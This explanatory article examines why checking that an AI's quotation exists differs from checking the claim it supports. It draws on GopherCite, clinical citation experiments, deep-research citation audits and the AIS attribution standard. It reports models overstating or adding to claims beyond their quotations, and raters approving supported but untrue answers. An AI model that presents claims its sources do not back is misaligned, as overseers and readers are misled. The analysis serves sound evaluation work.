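# Why verifying a quotation differs from verifying the claim it supports

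## What does a quotation check establish, and what does it leave open?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. Having a model back its statements with word-for-word quotations from documents can make the errors easier to catch. A program can then run a *quotation check*, which tests whether the quoted words appear in the document the answer cites. The statement a quotation is meant to support is the *claim*, and a quotation that passes the check is a *verified quotation*.

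The program only compares two strings of characters, so "verified" overstates the result. It does not check what the passage means in context, whether the passage establishes the claim, whether its writers had their facts right, or what other documents contain.

### Why overseers want quotations

An *overseer* is a person or a weaker AI system that must judge a more capable system's answers. This takes a lot of work. To be sure of a model's answer to a question about tax law, a person has to research the question from scratch, whereas reading two sentences of a statute takes a minute. The more capable the model is, the more of its answers lie beyond what that person could research at all.

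An early example is GopherCite, a version of the language model Gopher that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained to quote evidence (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, although Lake Placid did not host in 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and displayed a snippet of Wikipedia that names 1932 and 1980. A reader who trusts Wikipedia on the point can settle the question in seconds. Some rival systems offered only a link to a source, which leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence.

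In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) later measured how much time quotation saves. They had 31 paid annotators assess answers from seven systems to 480 questions, and timed how long the annotators took to decide whether the cited text backed a sentence. Paraphrasing an answer that consisted of quotations raised the time by more than 40%, and some freely worded answers took up to three times as long. The researchers' explanation is that the reader of a word-for-word quotation only has to check that it hasn't been taken out of context, while the reader of a reworded sentence must also compare it with the source.

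That explanation depends on the design of their quoted answers, in which 82% of the words were inside quotation marks, so there was hardly any separate claim for the quotations to support. When a system writes a claim in its own words and sets a quotation beside it, the reader again has to compare the two. The timings in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) fit this. Its citations were on average 45 times shorter than those of a system that cited whole documents, but annotators still needed roughly half as long to check them. Presumably they spent much of that time deciding whether the passage supported the statement, which is necessary however short the passage is.

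People may also skip a check that takes little effort. In a user study reported in *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that compared the claims in AI-written answers with claims and evidence from the source papers. They trusted these answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen kept them from using what the interface offered.

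### How GopherCite divided the work

GopherCite, an old system by the field's standards, separates the mechanical part of the job from the rest unusually clearly. The model fills in a template that has slots for a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document, with fixed marks between them (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). In a sample answer about the cartoon series *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is that of the Wikipedia article, and the quotation is a sentence that introduces four teenagers and "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

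The order of the slots matters. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a whole response splits into two factors, where c stands for the documents that a Google search has returned:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The second factor describes a search for a passage to support an answer that has already been written. The quotation may therefore not reveal why the model gave that answer, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to guarantee that it does.

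The quotations are exact because a small program restricts the model's output. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program tracks which slot the model is filling. It allows any token in the claim slot, but only the title of a supplied document in the title slot. In the quotation slot, it blocks every token that would produce a run of text absent from those documents, so the model cannot misquote there even when a misquotation is the most probable continuation.

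Read literally, however, the published rule lets a quotation break off in one sentence and resume in another, because the tokens it allows inside a quotation include those that begin a new one. The hand-written examples with which the researchers first prompted Gopher contain such splices, marked by an ellipsis. One reads "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". In the source, "The balance sheet" comes from the first sentence of a paragraph and the rest comes from the third, whose subject is "This statement". The splice is fair because the person who made it had read the paragraph.

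A parser, a program that splits the finished response into its parts, provides a further mechanical test. It catches responses that break the template, name a document outside the supplied set, leave a slot empty, contain a very short quotation, or contain a quotation that doesn't match the full source, ignoring capitalisation. The researchers needed the parser even with the restriction on tokens because their implementation of the restriction was a prototype. Without the restriction, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time after a brief round of training.

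Paid raters judged whether a quotation supported its claim. They saw a question and two candidate answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page it came from. They marked an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true. One question in the published samples is about the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". The model answered with a date in March 1977 and quoted the lyrics, which mention the pubs running dry but contain no date. The quotation was genuine, but the raters correctly marked the answer as unsupported.

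Menick and colleagues describe the two pieces of the task as "one mechanical and one human". The human piece was narrower than that phrase suggests. Raters were told that the evidence "is always a legitimate quotation from a Wikipedia article" and that they should assume Wikipedia to be correct. They saw no web address and were not allowed to look anything up, so they could judge only whether an isolated passage supported a claim, with just a page title to hint at the context. These were sensible limits for collecting thousands of ratings, which also served to train the system, but a "supported" verdict means only that the rater thought the passage fit the claim, which may still be false.

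Current systems have made the mechanical part of quotation checking even more reliable. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature for developers in which the model does not write out the quoted text. Software divides a plain-text document into sentences, the model outputs a reference to one or more of them, and the software copies out the words. The model therefore cannot misquote a sentence or cut it in half, but a following sentence that begins with "however" can still be left out. The mechanism does deliver the "valid pointers to the provided documents" promised in the documentation. The sample request there includes a two-sentence document about grass and sky with the note "This is a trustworthy document." The developer writes that note, and the model receives it as background information.

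Controlling the wording of a quotation does not by itself make it fit the claim better, and may make it fit worse. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares several ways of attaching citations. Constraining the model's citations made it better at identifying the evidence, but the citations it chose were less close in meaning to the claims beside them. Closeness of meaning is only a rough proxy for support, so this result suggests that support may have weakened but doesn't show by how much.

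### What counts as a match

Someone has to decide how closely a quotation must match the text to count as occurring in the document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give their rules in full in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave fourteen language models 222 invented clinical questions, along with sections of four medical guidelines, and asked them to support every clinical claim with a quotation. Their program accepts three kinds of match.

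An *exact* match agrees with the source character for character. A *normalised* match agrees after the program lower-cases both texts, converts curly quotation marks and the various dashes to plain ones, collapses runs of spaces, and strips out reference numbers, list bullets and table markup. For an *elided* match, the program splits the quotation at its ellipsis and ignores fragments shorter than ten characters. At least two fragments must remain, and each must occur in the section, in the original order.

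Normalisation is mostly harmless and sometimes necessary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 44.8% of citations matched exactly and another 23.9% matched only after normalisation, so an exact-match rule would have rejected the second group over formatting. For Claude Opus 5, a much larger model from the same company, 99.5% matched exactly.

A quotation that uses ellipses can pass the check and still misrepresent its source. Suppose a travel clinic's leaflet says, "We recommend the vaccine for all travellers to the region. We no longer recommend it for pregnant women." An answer quotes it as "We recommend the vaccine ... for pregnant women." Both fragments appear in the leaflet in the right order, and both are longer than ten characters, so the quotation passes even though it reverses the advice. Because short fragments are exempt, a program that follows the rule to the letter will also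 pass an invented "not" between two ellipses.

Zhang and colleagues found few elided quotations in their data. They made up 0.3% or less of the citations from eleven of the fourteen models, though 7.3% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. But these models had no incentive to get their answers accepted, and the rate could be quite different among models that are trying to do so. A cautious overseer can reject quotations that contain ellipses or have a person read every one.

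The result also depends on which text the program searches. In this experiment, the stored copies of the guidelines replace figures and tables with transcriptions by another language model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o misread a dose in a table, a quotation of the wrong dose would match exactly, and a quotation of the right one would fail. A passed check therefore shows only that the words occur in the stored copy, under whatever matching rule the program applies. The check is still useful, because about 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations failed even the relaxed rules, and a reader who trusted them would have relied on wording that the guideline sections did not contain.

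### Context, support, source reliability and representativeness

After the quotation is checked, four steps remain in verifying the claim. In an invented example that illustrates all four, an AI system claims that a drug called velorin prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure. It quotes the report of a clinical trial: "Patients who took velorin had 30% fewer strokes than patients who took a placebo." In every version of the example below, the report contains this sentence word for word.

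*Context* is the surrounding text and the kind of document, which determine what a passage asserts, if anything. In one version of the story, the quoted sentence comes from the part of the report that explains how the researchers planned the trial. The sentence before it is "Suppose the trial had ended as follows." The researchers were using a hypothetical result to work out how many patients they would need, so the quoted sentence asserts nothing about any real patient. A reader can find that out only by opening the report.

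Even if the quoted sentence appears in the results section and reports a real outcome, it may not support the claim. A passage *supports* a claim if what it asserts would, if true, establish the claim. If the patients in the trial all had diabetes and normal blood pressure, the result does not support a claim about people with high blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues call this scope inflation, and they list three other ways a claim can go beyond its quotation: it adds a detail, it turns "may" into "should" or "should" into "must", or it turns a correlation into a cause. If the passage establishes only part of the claim, the support is partial. The strictest form of support is *entailment*, in which the claim cannot be false if the passage is true. Worledge and colleagues write it as Q ⇒ u, where Q is the quotations, read in their original context, and u is the sentence they accompany. Under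 that definition, the sentence may omit information or state a logical consequence of the quotations, but it may not add anything.

*Source reliability* is how far we can trust what a source asserts to be true. Suppose the patients in the trial did have high blood pressure, but a clerk swapped the labels of the two groups, so the placebo group actually had fewer strokes. The report asserts the sentence in earnest, and the sentence would support the claim if it were true, but it is false, and rereading the report will not reveal the error. Researchers who study quotation tend to set this step aside. Worledge and colleagues assume that pages found through Google are reasonably trustworthy, and say that testing this assumption could require expert knowledge and a comparison of several sources. Menick and colleagues considered a list of approved sources but rejected it as a full solution, because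 even Wikipedia has errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. Good sources can also become outdated, as when a guideline is right when it is published but wrong a few years later, even though its wording hasn't changed.

*Representativeness* is whether the quoted passage agrees with the relevant evidence as a whole. In the last version, the labels are correct and the patients who took velorin did have fewer strokes. But five other trials, equally large and in the same kind of patients, found no difference between velorin and a placebo. Although the quotation and the report are both accurate, a reader who sees only the quoted sentence will form a view that the full evidence doesn't support, and someone who wants to sell velorin has a reason to quote only that trial.

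Each step takes more work than the last. Checking the context requires the document, checking the support requires careful reading and sometimes a specialist, and checking the source requires information from outside the document. Checking representativeness requires a survey of the literature, which is close to the research that the quotation was supposed to spare the overseer.

### Two routes from a passage to a claim

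Whether the overseer needs that survey depends on the claim. If the AI system had claimed only that, in this trial, patients who took velorin had fewer strokes than patients who took a placebo, the quoted sentence would entail the claim. The claim would then be true if the sentence asserts in context what it appears to assert and that assertion is true, whatever the five other trials found. This is the *entailment route*, and representativeness does not matter on it.

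Because the other five trials found no effect, an overseer might still suspect that somebody in the sixth mixed up the labels. That would be a doubt about whether the passage is true, so it belongs under source reliability. Once the overseer has settled that the passage is true, nothing else in the literature can undermine the modest claim.

The original claim, that velorin prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure, has no such protection. One trial makes it likelier without guaranteeing it, and this is the *likelihood route*. Some invented numbers show how far the rest of the evidence can move the verdict. Let the overseer start at even odds that velorin works. Let a positive trial be four times as likely if the drug works as if it does not, and let a flat trial be twice as likely if it does not work. The trials are independent of one another, given the truth about the drug. After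 reading the quoted sentence, the overseer should hold odds of 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80%. Each flat trial then halves the odds, and five of them divide the odds by 32:

4 × (1/2)^5 = 4/32 = 1/8

Odds of 1 to 8 correspond to a probability of about 11%. The overseer has gone from fairly confident to fairly doubtful, even though the quoted sentence is true and accurately quoted.

A quotation that entails the claim saves the overseer work only when there are good grounds to trust the source on that very point, as with a court's record of its own judgment or a company's statement of its own prices. Suppose a system quotes a textbook that says "Velorin prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure." The sentence entails the claim, but to judge whether the textbook is reliable on this point, the overseer still has to ask about all six trials behind it, which is the same survey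 of the literature that the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some claims have no short passage that entails them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Unless a document states this, the evidence is a list of every president's occupations. Other claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that joins them, which GopherCite could not provide because it gave only one quotation per answer. Many of the claims that matter most to an overseer are also general or negative, such as that a treatment is safe or that a program has no security hole.

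### A floor under the entailment route

On the entailment route it is possible to calculate how much an overseer may rely on a batch of claims, given how often each step fails. Take a large number of claims, each with a verified quotation that is supposed to entail it, and let the failure rates be these (they are invented):

- context, 2%: the passage, read in its place, does not assert what it appears to assert;
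- entailment, 10%: what the passage appears to assert does not entail the claim;
- source, 5%: what the source does assert at that point is false.

A claim that escapes all three faults is true, because a true assertion entails it. The share of claims with at least one fault is largest when no claim has more than one, and then it equals the sum of the rates:

2% + 10% + 5% = 17%

At least 83% of the claims are therefore established, however the faults overlap. If the faults were independent, the share would be 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 83.8%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 90%, because entailment failures alone affect 10% of the claims. The share of claims that are true may be higher than the share that are established, because a claim can be true even if its quotation doesn't establish it.

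The quotation check affects a fourth term in this sum, the rate of invented quotations. If 4% of the quotations are invented and nobody has checked them, the floor is 79%. A perfect check would remove the inventions and raise the floor to 83%, but no further, because the other three rates describe quotations whose wording is already correct. To get above 83%, an overseer has to work on one of the other steps. Halving the entailment failures would raise the floor from 83% to 88%, a larger gain than the perfect check's four points.

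The guaranteed share is lower for answers that depend on several such claims. It drops to 66% with two claims, and with six the faults could add up to more than 100%, so the calculation guarantees nothing. The likelihood route gives no guaranteed minimum without a further estimate of how often the unquoted evidence weighs against the claim. The string-matching program can't measure any of these rates. Somebody has to take a sample of verified quotations, open the documents and count.

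## How often do genuine quotations fail to establish the claims attached to them?

In the invented figures at the end of the last section, 10% of verified quotations failed to entail their claims. Real rates appear to be higher. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical experiment at Johns Hopkins University, even the most successful of the fourteen models went beyond the quotation in 21% of the claims that had a verified one. Claude Opus 5, which almost never misquoted, went beyond the quotation in 62% of such claims.

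### From a claim to full support

The models had to answer each clinical question in two or three short sentences and place a short quotation after every claim. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. A program looked for a citation attached to each one and ran the quotation check described earlier. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged how much of each claim the verified quotations supported.

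For this last step, the judge saw the question, the claim and its quotations, but not the guideline. It could choose full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. Full support required the quotations to directly state every point of the claim, and if the judge was unsure between two verdicts, it had to choose the less generous one. The judge treated the question as background, so it did not mark down a claim about a pregnant patient when the quotation didn't mention her pregnancy.

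The table follows the claims of eight of the models through these stages. Each percentage is a share of all that model's claims.

| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a verified quotation | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
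| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Many claims from the two small models at the bottom fail the early checks because the models leave out citations or misquote. Almost all of the larger models' claims pass every check before the last column. Claude Opus 5 has a verified quotation for 98.0% of its claims but full support for 37.1%. A quotation check alone could not distinguish it from GPT-5.4, which has twice the rate of full support.

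Complete mismatches are rare. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had a verified quotation. The judge rated 55% of these claims as fully supported by their quotations, 43% as partly supported, and just under 2% as unsupported. It found only two contradictions.

### How far to trust the 37%

Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 70 claims themselves, without seeing its verdicts. They report the agreement as Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

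kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One annotator agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70 claims, or 91.4%. Given how often each of them used each verdict, they would have agreed on 39.6% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.858. Kappa for the other annotator was 0.810. Both values are high for a task of this kind.

Whenever the annotators disagreed with the judge, they were more lenient. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, but they also rated four or five of the 30 partly supported claims as fully supported. If the same happened across all of Opus 5's partial verdicts, its full-support rate would be about 45% to 47%. This is a rough estimate from 30 claims, and the annotators are also authors on the paper, but it suggests that the judge was a little harsh.

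The headline figure for Opus 5 is the lowest from three runs of the whole experiment; the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. But a different AI judge, Grok 4.3, was much stricter, finding full support for 30% of Opus 5's claims with a verified quotation, against 38% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 39% for GPT-5 mini. (A later section covers the reliability of AI judges in general.) So the exact percentage is uncertain, but under every judge and in every round, Opus 5 fully supported fewer than half of its claims.

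### Four ways to go beyond a quotation

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls into the four types mentioned in the previous section. The most common is the *unsupported addition*, in which the claim includes a point that is absent from the quotation. In their example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should receive counselling about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. The quotation covers the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time.

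In the other three types, the quotation does address the point and the claim overstates it. Variations on the aspirin case, invented here, show how:

- *Strength inflation*: the quotation says that the patient "should" receive counselling, and the claim says that she "must".
- *Scope inflation*: the quotation limits the advice to women who already have high blood pressure, and the claim gives it to all pregnant women.
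- *Causal upgrade*: the quotation reports that women who took aspirin had preeclampsia less often, and the claim says that aspirin prevented it.

Of the 3,145 shortfalls across the fourteen models, 2,725 (87%) were unsupported additions. Strength inflation accounted for 293, scope inflation for 115 and causal upgrades for only 12. Causal upgrades might be much more common with other documents, since clinical guidelines mostly issue recommendations, while news reports and observational studies contain more correlations that can be misread as causation.

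The large first category includes some errors that a reader would call inflated scope, so it isn't reassuring by itself. The judge could use that label only if the quotation named the narrower group. The quoted sentence in the velorin example refers only to "patients", so a claim about people with high blood pressure would count as an unsupported addition, even though the trial had enrolled a different group.

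Long sentences are harder to support fully because they contain more points, and every point must be supported. Of the claims with a verified quotation, 335 of Opus 5's 645 had at least 35 words, compared with 154 of GPT-5.4's 527. But length explains only a small part of the gap between the models. Opus 5 fully supported 38% of these claims, and GPT-5.4 77%. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long sentences but kept its own success rate for each, its overall rate would have been about 45%. Even for sentences under 25 words, the rates were 59% for Opus 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4.

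### Evidence that the models read but did not quote

A missing quotation doesn't mean the claim is false, or even that the model made it up. The guideline sentence right after the passage Opus 5 quoted may well specify when to start aspirin. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by giving DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, along with every guideline section the answering model had read. They asked it to copy passages that supported the whole claim, and a program then checked that the copied passages appeared in those sections.

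For Opus 5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 such claims, which raises the share of claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini all ended up near 93%. The larger models' main fault in this experiment was therefore quoting too little, since they had usually read something that supported the rest of the sentence.

The recovered figures are less certain than the original ones because the paper reports no human check of them. The program confirmed only that the recovered passages were genuine. An AI model again judged whether they supported the claims, but this time it had been asked to find support, which may have made it more likely to report it.

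Even if every recovery was sound, 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims still lack full support. Thirteen had no verified quotation. In 31, the model added something for which the researchers recovered no evidence. The other 54 were overstatements, for which the researchers did not run the search. Overstatements made up about one in seven of Opus 5's original shortfalls, but they are more than half of the remaining 98. They are also harder to repair by quoting more, because a longer quotation from a source that says "should" still doesn't support a claim that says "must".

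Readers of the answer cannot tell these groups apart without opening the cited source. The aspirin sentence looks the same whether the guideline gives the twelfth week, gives the sixteenth, or doesn't specify when to start.

The instructions caused part of the problem. The original prompt called for "a SHORT verbatim passage copied from the section text". A further run changed only this instruction, calling instead for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes". Among claims with a verified quotation, the rate of full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average, while the quotations became 27% longer. The share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and reached about 88% for both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4. For GPT-4.1 mini it fell from 13.2% to 8.3%, because the model attached citations to fewer claims. An overseer should use the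 stricter prompt, but even with it, nearly half of Opus 5's claims lacked full support.

The researchers regard their set-up as close to a best case. GPT-4o mini wrote each question from a particular subsection of a guideline, so the answer was always in the collection, whereas real clinicians also ask questions that the guidelines don't cover. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models tested, also filtered the claims, judged their support and searched for missing evidence. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured its own answers when judging support, but could not rule out an effect at the earlier stages. They also stress that full support does not make a claim clinically correct.

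### Audits of ordinary citations

Most AI systems that cite sources link to a page without quoting it. Several groups have audited how often those pages support the claims they are cited for.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as *deep research agents*, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. A program split each report into pairs of one sentence and one cited page and tested whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of pairs.

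The paper calls this last score factual accuracy, which is misleading because a true sentence with the wrong link counts as inaccurate. A pair fails if the page contradicts the sentence, if the page doesn't contain the fact, or if the judge is unsure.

Cited pages supported the facts less often when models could search more. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice before writing, the cited pages backed the facts in 78.6% of pairs. With up to 150 uses, this fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, while the links and topics stayed good throughout. The researchers suspect that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. The trend is plausible, but the published results don't give the number of pairs at each tool limit, so it is hard to know how noisy they are. The main comparison may also rest on fewer queries than the 130 the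 paper describes, because no whole number of successes out of 130 gives the reported success rates of 83.3% and 96.7%. Those rates fit 30 queries or a multiple of 30.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems on 20 queries. An AI judge checked whether the cited pages supported the sentences in the final reports that needed a citation. It found support for 58.7% of these sentences for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the other two use to assemble their reports.

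Because these systems pass text between several AI models, the researchers could trace each failure through the logs. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were statements with no basis in what the responsible model had been given. The rest were citation mistakes. In one case, a note correctly quoted Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to it, but the final report paraphrased the note and dropped the link. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. A low score can therefore result mainly from citation mistakes in one system and from unsupported content in another.

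In the same audit, Hirsch and colleagues also measured the context step, which is rarely done. AI-Q and MS-Agent both copy word-for-word snippets from web pages for later use, and the judge was asked whether the full page supported each snippet as it would read alone. It found that 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's were not supported, because the extraction had removed something the reader needed. These rates are low, but they come from fewer than 200 snippets per system, and the paper's human check covered a different kind of verdict. Judge errors could account for a good part of them.

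The oldest of the audits is SourceCheckup, a program that tests the references in AI-written medical answers. It breaks each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare them with the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by the program's developers, covers five models and 1,200 questions. For the best model, GPT-4 with web search, the sources did not support up to 30% of statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. One response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current in both directions and use less energy. The version in *Nature Communications* (2025) covers seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources,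 and about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. All these models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Why the rates cannot be lined up

The studies count different things, so we can't rank their figures or subtract one from another to see what exact quotations add.

| Study | What the judge compares | Claims without a citation | Share supported |
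|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a sentence with its quotations alone | count as failures | 13% to 78%, by model |
| Onweller and colleagues | a sentence with one cited page at a time | not scored | 24% to 77%, by model |
| Hirsch and colleagues | a sentence with all the pages it cites | count as failures | 7%, 29% and 59%, by system |
| Stanford HAI | a statement with every source in the response | pass if any source supports them | about 70% for the best model |

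Whether uncited statements count as failures can by itself change a result substantially. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, found that the cited text supported 5,735 of 12,175 medical statements with a direct citation, or 47.1%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting these as failures, as the rules of Hirsch and colleagues would, lowers the rate to 33.4%.

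The treatment of partial support can change a figure even more. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, 37.4% of 4,649 citations to real papers supported the claim and another 46.7% supported part of it, so the support rate could be reported as 37% or 84%. Studies also define full support differently. The judge in the Johns Hopkins experiment had to find every point of the claim in the quotation. Hirsch and colleagues told their judge to call a statement fully supported if the documents back "most information" in it.

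Sentences also fail more often than single facts. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 "atomic" claims, each of which states one thing. That rate is much lower than in the other audits, but a sentence can contain several atomic claims. If it contains four, and each independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, there is a 37% chance that at least one lacks support.

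Splitting up the sources has the opposite effect to splitting up the claims. Suppose a sentence gives a drug's dose and its price, and cites one page for each. The sentence passes if the judge reads both pages together. Onweller and colleagues pair each page with the sentence and score the pairs separately, so a strict judge would fail both. Their program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, a citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.

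Finally, the rate depends on how much of a source the judge reads. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that cutting the cited text at a fixed length inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold, because the support may come after the cutoff. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when they scored relevance. In describing their fact check, they don't say whether they applied the same limit. If they did, some of the facts they recorded as absent may have appeared further down the page.

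The closest to a fair comparison between the clinical quotations and these audits uses Opus 5's 85.1% rather than its 37.1%. An auditor who reads a whole web page checks whether support appears anywhere in the source, as the researchers did when they searched the guideline sections for missing evidence. The clinical models still had an easier task because they received a few relevant guideline sections, while the deep research systems had to find their own pages on the open web.

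## Can a claim be fully supported by its quotation and still be false?

Yes, because support guarantees that a claim is true only if the quoted passage is true. The velorin report with the swapped labels fully supported a false claim. Audits that compare sentences with their sources cannot detect such errors. To find out how often supported answers are false, someone has to judge their truth separately, as DeepMind's researchers did for GopherCite in 2022.

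### GopherCite's supported but untrue answers

Menick and colleagues had raters assess GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw popular falsehoods from people and models. With the quotation in view, raters judged whether an answer was supported and whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question. In a separate exercise, raters saw the same answers without their quotations, next to the dataset's correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether each was truthful, meaning literally true of the real world, and whether it was informative.

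| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |
| Gopher, without quotations | not applicable | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |

Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% of its answers were truthful. Even if all the truthful answers were also supported and plausible, another 36.9% were supported and plausible but not truthful. So at least 62% of the answers that satisfied raters were untrue.

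Adding quotations barely changed the combined score for truth and information, but GopherCite was truthful less often than plain Gopher. The drop in truthfulness comes entirely from replies that were truthful but uninformative, such as "I don't know". These made up 9.8% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's, because the researchers had trained GopherCite always to answer the question.

In one published example, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as supported. The quotation is accurate about the slogan, but it doesn't support the claim that the drink gives anyone wings. Raters could have noticed this without more context, because the word "slogan" is in the quotation.

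GopherCite was also asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a sentence about Guy Montag, a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses that hide them. Read alone, the sentence could describe a real man, but the page's title, *Fahrenheit 451*, shows that he is a character in a novel, so the sentence is not evidence about real firemen. The quotation lacked this context, although the raters could see the title.

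Both pages were accurate, so a bad source didn't make either answer false. By a strict standard, the raters should have rejected both answers. Their instructions told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, and their comments suggest they noticed that the claims weren't true. Menick and colleagues point out that their earlier rating data did not deal with metaphor, satire or fiction. They add that the format encourages such answers, since there may be no document denying Red Bull's powers for a model to quote.

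The raters rejected GopherCite's answer when it quoted a joke article to explain that the lines on your palm mean "you are a heartless pig". When someone had written an article debunking a misconception, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite quoted the article and gave a true answer.

The researchers published examples but didn't count the causes, so the 36.9% can't be read as the rate at which sources are wrong. Lenient rating probably accounts for a good deal of it. The questions were also chosen to be tricky, and Gopher is several generations behind current models, which might make such mistakes far less often. The more durable finding is that people shown a genuine quotation may approve an answer they would reject if asked whether it was true.

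### What holds "according to" a source

Some researchers measure support without judging truth at all. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called *Attributable to Identified Sources*, or AIS. A system provides a statement s and a set of passages P. The statement, read as of a time t, is attributable to P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

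"According to P, s."

To apply the test, an annotator has to know what the statement means. In the paper's main example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old." The annotator can't test that sentence on its own, so they consider what it means in the conversation, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this kind of paraphrase an *explicature*. The passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the statement is attributable to the passage even though his age never appears there.

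AIS is looser than entailment because it relies on what an ordinary hearer would accept. One of the paper's hard cases is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558. But the hearer has to know that these films are the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions.

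Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each statement in two stages. The annotators first read the statement without the source and decided whether they could understand it, because seeing the source makes it easy to fill in what a vague statement leaves out. Then they read the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the statement. They were instructed to fail a statement if it was misleadingly worded, changed a small detail or left out important context.

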